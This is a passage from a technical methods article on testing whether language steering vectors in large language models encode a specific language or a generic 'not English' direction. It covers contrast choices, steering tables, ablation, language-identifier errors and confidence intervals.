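The vectors and settings should not depend on any data from the held-out languages. Developers often don't publish their training mixture. The best substitute is to find which foreign language the unsteered model writes most often when a prompt leaves the language open. This measures the model's starting preference rather than its training data, but that preference is what a generic push away from English would amplify.

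Four further kinds of text help to rule out simpler explanations:

- Random tokens contain fragments of many languages but no coherent text in any of them.
- Computer code differs from English prose without being a foreign language.
- Romanised Japanese or Russian keeps the language but changes the script.
- English sentences full of East African names and places keep the language but change the topic.

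Names can mislead ordinary language identifiers. For example, Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenLID-v3* that a Serbian article about Croatia can get the wrong label because of the names in it. A direction computed from Swahili news could have the same weakness if the English contrast sentences aren't translations of the same articles.

Wong and colleagues split their data into three sets, one for building vectors, one for choosing settings and one for the final evaluation. Every step below needs the same split.

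### Building the vector in three ways

Let μ be a language's average activation at some layer, with sw for Swahili. All languages should use translations of the same sentences. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* leaves out the marker at the start of each text, on the assumption that it carries little information about the language. The three vectors to compare are:

1. The English contrast, μ_sw − μ_en.
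2. The peer contrast, μ_sw minus the average for Spanish, French and Japanese.
3. The mixed contrast, μ_sw minus the average for six languages: English and the five in the first five rows of the table.

The peer contrast excludes Zulu because subtracting a related language would hide a direction shared by the language group. The generic component g cancels in the peer contrast, but one-sixth of it remains in the mixed contrast.

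The contrast set in a paper's description may not be the one that matters when the model runs. *ReCoVeR* first subtracts the average over all languages, which we can call a. If the prompt is in one language and the answer should be in another, it then steers with the difference between the two languages' vectors. For an English prompt and a Swahili answer this gives

(μ_sw − a) − (μ_en − a) = μ_sw − μ_en.

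The average cancels out, leaving an ordinary English-contrast vector. Anyone testing a published method should therefore check which vector its code finally adds to the activations.

Cosines between directions are a quick first check, provided that we compare them with the baseline of 0.5 for vectors that all subtract English. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used a more informative method in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*. They built vectors for idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm in up to six languages, then split each language's vector into a part along the average of the other languages' vectors for the same figure of speech and a residual. The average steered at least as well as the language's own vector, and the residual steered worse.

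This result was encouraging for figurative language because it meant that the skill transfers between languages. For language identity, the same result would be evidence that the directions have collapsed into a general "not English" direction. If steering with the average of the Spanish, French and Japanese English-contrast vectors made the model produce Swahili as often as steering with the Swahili vector did, the Swahili vector would contain nothing useful that is specific to Swahili.

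The split also needs a baseline, because subtracting English from every language gives the vectors a common part even when there is no generic component. In the toy model, with the shared average taken over three other languages, about 38% of the Swahili vector's squared length lies along that average when there is no generic component. The figure is 78% when the generic component is twice as long as a specific one.

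The shared average also works well as a generic vector for steering, but an average that includes Spanish and French partly pushes the model towards Spanish. To find the fallback language, it's better to average over several languages unrelated to the suspected one.

### Reading: one score per language

The reading step projects new text onto the vector v and reports a score for every language. A convenient scale sets English to 0 and Swahili to 1:

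score(X) = (μ_X − μ_en)·v / (μ_sw − μ_en)·v

Here the averages come from the test sentences, not the ones used to build v. The toy model predicts the following scores:

| Test language | English contrast, no generic component | English contrast, γ = 2s | Peer contrast, any γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated held-out language | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0 |
| One of the three peers | 0.5 | 0.83 | −0.33 |

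A score of 0.5 for Turkish along the English contrast isn't evidence of a "not English" signal, because we would expect that score even without one. The peer contrast is easier to interpret because held-out languages should score about the same as English. Zulu's score along the peer contrast estimates how much its language-specific component overlaps with Swahili's. A score of 0.8 would mean that the vector represents Bantu languages in general more than Swahili in particular.

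Averages can hide overlap between individual sentences, so the results should also include the share of sentences in each language that exceed the threshold. That share matters most to anyone who wants to use the direction as a detector. If one message in 1,000 is in Swahili, and a probe accepts every Swahili message and 1% of the rest, only about one in 11 accepted messages is in Swahili. Fedorova and colleagues cite a real case in which a language identifier with a median F-score of 98% on benchmark data produced web corpora with a median precision of only 5%.

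The same set of languages works for single neurons and SAE features, with LAPE or any other selectivity measure in place of the projection.

### Checking whether the model responds to the direction

A direction can separate texts well even if later layers don't use it. A perturbation test can check whether they do without generating any text. Small random changes to an early activation usually have little effect on later layers, possibly because the model suppresses noise. If the model uses a direction, a smaller change along it than along a random direction should be enough to affect those layers.

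The test is to rotate the activation at the last token towards the candidate direction, keeping its length fixed, and measure how far the activations near the end of the model move. In Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B, difference-of-means vectors from English to Mandarin, built from thirty matched prompts per language, had an effect at much smaller angles than random directions did. SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones. These results are preliminary and come from ten held-out prompts.

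Passing the test suggests that the direction matters to the model, but it doesn't show that the direction represents Mandarin, because a strong generic "not English" component would also produce an early response. Steering the Qwen model along this vector made up to about 80% of its output tokens Mandarin, but Mandarin is probably the foreign language Qwen knows best, so a generic vector might do the same. A useful extension would compare the English contrast, the peer contrast and the shared average at the same angles. If the model responded strongly to the shared average but no more to the peer contrast than to noise, most of its response to the English contrast would be generic.

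Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it, because the perturbations were in early layers. Chou and colleagues controlled the output language with single SAE features, most successfully in later layers.

### Writing: the target-by-output table

In the writing step, the tester steers the model and counts the outputs in each language. The prompts should not name a language, and should include both ordinary English openings and requests to translate into an unnamed language, which mainly test whether the vector can select a language. A question in Turkish is the hardest case for a generic vector, since an answer in Turkish is already "not English". *CLaS-Bench* provides such questions, with 70 translated into each of its 32 languages.

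Asking the model which language it is using can't replace this step, because a direction can change the model's answer without changing the language it writes in.

The full set of runs includes all three Swahili vectors, the vectors for the other languages, the shared average, several random vectors and a run without steering. Within each layer, every vector should have the same length. Liu and colleagues set steering strength relative to the typical length of an activation at the chosen layer, which makes strengths easier to compare across layers and models. Testing perhaps four strengths, from one that barely changes the output to one that starts to damage it, would show whether the target language replaces the fallback language as steering gets stronger.

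Random vectors can have surprisingly large effects. On math problems in Vietnamese, the features Song and colleagues selected raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 48.2% to 51.8%, but random features raised it to 52.3%. The best random controls for language steering are differences between activations on randomly chosen texts. They lie in directions along which real activations vary, so they are a tougher comparison than vectors of random numbers.

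Tables of this kind exist for other purposes. *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024) identifies the language of every line and word a model writes and compiles the results into matrices, but its models are prompted rather than steered. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) publishes a full table for steering, but it covers six levels of thinking, from remembering to creating, rather than languages. When the model was steered with the difference-of-means vector for "remember", only about a tenth of its outputs were at that level.

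In the same table, two language models, GPT-4o and Claude, judged the "remember" outputs. They roughly agreed on the success rate (9.7% and 13.1%) but disagreed about the failures. GPT-4o put 52% of the outputs under "understand" and 36% under "analyse", while Claude put 6% and 80% there. The collapse claim depends on how the failures are classified, so agreement on the success rate isn't enough to support it.

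### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. Each vector steers the model on the same 100 English prompts, with one output per prompt.

| Vector | Spanish output | French output | Swahili output | English output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 92 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| French | 55 | 38 | 0 | 7 |
| Swahili | 80 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Random, same length | 3 | 1 | 0 | 96 |

The Spanish vector produces Spanish 92% of the time, but the Swahili vector does so 80% of the time, so most of the Spanish vector's success requires nothing specific to Spanish. Testing the Spanish vector alone would have made it look specific. The random vector shows that not every disturbance of this size makes the model write Spanish.

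The French vector is only partly specific to French. It produces Spanish more often than French, but it produces French far more often than the other vectors do. The ratio of French to Spanish outputs is 38 to 55 with the French vector and 8 to 80 with the Swahili vector, so the odds of French over Spanish are about seven times higher with the French vector. At this strength, that effect is not enough to overcome the model's tendency to produce Spanish.

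The Swahili vector succeeded four times in 100. A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain that figure is. The usual formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.2% to 7.8%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show by simulation that such intervals are too narrow for small samples. With 100 data points, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

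(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed proportion, n the number of outputs and z = 1.96. With p = 0.04 and n = 100 this becomes (0.0592 ± 0.0429)/1.0384, or 1.6% to 9.8%. The difference between the formulas matters most for empty cells. For the Spanish vector's zero Swahili outputs, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, as if Swahili were impossible. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%.

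The four Swahili outputs also don't establish that the vector contains anything specific to Swahili. Since all the vectors were tested on the same prompts, we can compare them with an exact McNemar test, as Liu and colleagues did for their steered and unsteered outputs. The test considers only prompts on which two vectors gave different results. Here, four prompts produced Swahili with the Swahili vector but not with the French one, and none did the reverse. If the two vectors were equally likely to produce Swahili, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. Six such prompts and no reversals would lower the probability to about 3%.

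Larger tables need a correction for multiple comparisons. Twelve vectors and twelve languages give 144 cells, and testing each at the 5% level would produce about seven false alarms. Liu and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. Five answers to each of 20 prompts give less information than one answer to each of 100 prompts, because answers to the same prompt resemble one another. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual confidence intervals also fail on such clustered data.

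An average success rate leaves out most of the information in this table. The three vectors hit their targets 45% of the time on average. Three copies of the same vector could average at most one-third, so the vectors have not completely collapsed into one. But the average doesn't show the 80 Spanish outputs in the Swahili row.

The model might start in Swahili and then switch to Spanish, so even that row doesn't prove that the Swahili vector is generic. Recording the language of each sentence, not just of the whole output, would reveal any switch.

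### Removing: the loss in every language

The last step is to remove the direction from the model's activations and measure how much worse the model predicts text in each language. Deng and colleagues and Wong and colleagues did this for SAE features. The proposed extension is to remove the Swahili difference-of-means vectors and measure the change in every language, including the held-out ones.

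If removing the English-contrast vector harms most non-English languages but removing the peer-contrast vector harms only Swahili, the English contrast contained both a general "not English" part and a part specific to Swahili. Absolute losses differ between languages for reasons such as tokenization, so the comparison should use each language's change from its baseline.

The result can depend on which layers are changed. When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed language-specific features in every layer of Llama 3.2 1B, performance on a test of pronoun understanding seemed to drop across languages. Suppressing them only in the middle layers changed almost nothing. Damage across all languages might therefore come from intervening in too many layers, while a lack of damage might come from removing the direction only in layers where the model doesn't need it.

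Removing random directions in the same layers helps to separate these cases. When Song and colleagues suppressed the features chosen for Thai, English mathematics accuracy fell from 56.9% to 54.0%. Suppressing random features instead lowered it to 55.2%, so more than half of the drop did not depend on which features they chose.

### When the language identifier is wrong

Errors by the language identifier can look just like collapse. Tichý and Libovický (2026), in *CHALIS*, collected short sentences that native speakers or advanced students accepted as correct in both of two related languages. "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), for example, is both Czech and Slovak. An unbiased identifier might be expected to divide such sentences fairly evenly, but most of the tested ones favoured the larger language:

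| Sentences correct in both languages | fastText | OpenLID | GlotLID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese and Galician: labelled Portuguese | 85% | 68% | 97% |
| Spanish and Catalan: labelled Spanish | 76% | 72% | 81% |
| Czech and Slovak: labelled Czech | 38% | 91% | 83% |

Even if a Galician vector worked perfectly, GlotLID could label nearly all of the model's answers Portuguese if they were short and ambiguous. It would then look as if the model had switched from a poorly represented language to a better represented one. The identifiers also disagree, since fastText favors Slovak over Czech while the other two strongly favor Czech. *GlotLID (2023)*, which introduced the identifier of that name, reports that most of its worst confusions are between closely related languages or varieties, such as varieties of Arabic, or Hindi and Awadhi.

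Transliteration causes even larger errors. The same three identifiers failed completely on Russian, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Serbian and Macedonian text in Latin letters, but were almost perfect on the original Cyrillic. If steering made a model write romanised Russian, the table would list the output as some other language.

Some identifiers also mislabel correct outputs as English. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, used the identifier langid.py to filter English lines out of web text in 109 languages. They had to exempt Shona, Southern Sotho, Irish and two other languages because it mistook too much text in those languages for English. In a steering experiment, the same error would make a working Shona vector look weaker than it is. The researchers also tested eight identifiers and concluded that existing benchmarks overstate accuracy on web text for many languages.

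A language identifier can only assign labels it has, so it's worth checking before the experiment that it covers every language and script in the table. Fedorova and colleagues report that about half of the "Bosnian" in one large web corpus was Serbian in Latin letters, because the identifier recognised Serbian only in Cyrillic.

Using two language identifiers helps, but discarding outputs on which they disagree can bias the results. On Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian posts from Twitter users, Fedorova and colleagues found that GlotLID and their own OpenLID-v3 never agreed, so requiring agreement would have discarded every post. Reporting disagreements in a separate column keeps those outputs in the results, and a speaker of the language can then read a sample of them.

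A further check is to run the identifier on human-written text in every language, cut to the length of the model's outputs. If it labels 30% of real Galician passages as Portuguese, then getting 70 Galician and 30 Portuguese labels from a Galician vector would not be evidence of collapse, because 100 outputs in perfect Galician would give the same counts on average.

### Broken text, tuned settings and missing ability

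Most language identifiers assign a language to any input, even nonsense. Fedorova and colleagues describe "trash bin" languages, whose labels are wrongly given to code, broken characters and text in unsupported languages. In one web corpus, the trash bin was Ligurian, a regional language of Italy. If a steered model produces nonsense, an identifier might therefore label it as an unusual language, which could be mistaken for the model's fallback language. OpenLID-v3 has a separate class for text that is not in any language, and the target-by-output table needs a column for that class.

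The risk of damaging the text depends on the layer as well as the steering strength. In *CLaS-Bench*, a strength of 1 was enough for difference-of-means vectors in early layers, while vectors around layer 20 worked best at a strength of 5. Strong steering severely damaged the text when applied to early layers but not late ones. The benchmark also uses a language model to grade every answer's relevance from 0 to 2, which helps catch fluent text that ignores the question.

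Kirtane and Huang check for damage with a ratio of perplexities, which compares how predictable steered and unsteered responses are to the original model. When steering switches the language, this ratio can make a good Swahili answer to an English question look broken, because the answer is unexpected. It can also miss damage such as a long string of repeated digits, which is highly predictable. Measuring perplexity after a Swahili prompt and counting repeated phrases separately would reduce both problems.

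If researchers choose the layer and strength using the test prompts, any vector will look better than it is. Suppose a vector has a true success rate of 4% at each of 20 settings, and each setting is tested on 100 outputs. If the results are independent, the best setting will show a success rate of about 8% on average. Schut and colleagues avoided part of this problem by choosing steering strengths on 50 held-out prompts, but they reported results for the best layers. *CLaS-Bench* reports each method at its best setting.

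Settings tuned on Spanish might also be too weak for Swahili. One solution is to tune the settings for each vector on its own validation prompts and also report results for all vectors at one common setting. The common setting keeps the rows comparable, and the individual settings show how well each vector can work when tuned.

Finally, steering can't make a model write a language it doesn't know. The simplest check is to ask for the language directly. *CLaS-Bench* includes this comparison for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with scores out of 100 that combine language and relevance:

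| Target language | Asked in English | Difference-of-means vector |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 83.8 | 49.8 |
| Georgian | 80.3 | 32.9 |
| Maltese | 68.7 | 15.6 |
| Tibetan | 33.5 | 8.5 |

The model can clearly write Swahili, Georgian and Maltese, so a lack of ability can't explain most of the gap. These three languages would be good places to look for collapse, by counting the wrong-language outputs to see whether one language dominates. The Tibetan result is much harder to interpret because the model also does poorly when asked to write Tibetan.

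### From results to a label

The steps can give different answers because a vector may reliably identify a language without controlling it. Some vectors, like the French one in the worked example, will fall between the categories. In the table below, the *shared average* is the average of other languages' English-contrast vectors.

| Reading | Writing | Removing | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target scores high along the peer contrast | The target appears far more often than with the shared average or other languages' vectors | The loss rises mainly in the target | Specific |
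| Relatives, or languages in the same script, score nearly as high as the target | Most misses are in those languages, and distant languages' vectors don't produce them as often | The loss rises across the group | Group-level |
| Unrelated foreign languages score almost as high as the target along the English contrast | The outputs resemble those from the shared average, often with one dominant language | The loss rises by similar amounts in most foreign languages | Generic |
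| Only the target scores high along the peer contrast | Another language appears at every usable strength, although the model can write the target on request | The loss rises mainly in the target | Specific for detection, undecided for control |
| The target scores high, but the test includes no other foreign language | The target appears often, but it is also the model's fallback language | Only the target and English have results | Undecided |
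| Any pattern | The outputs are mostly English or unreadable, or resemble those from random vectors | The effect is no larger than for random directions | Undecided |
| Any pattern | The model can't write the target even on request | Any pattern | Undecided for control |
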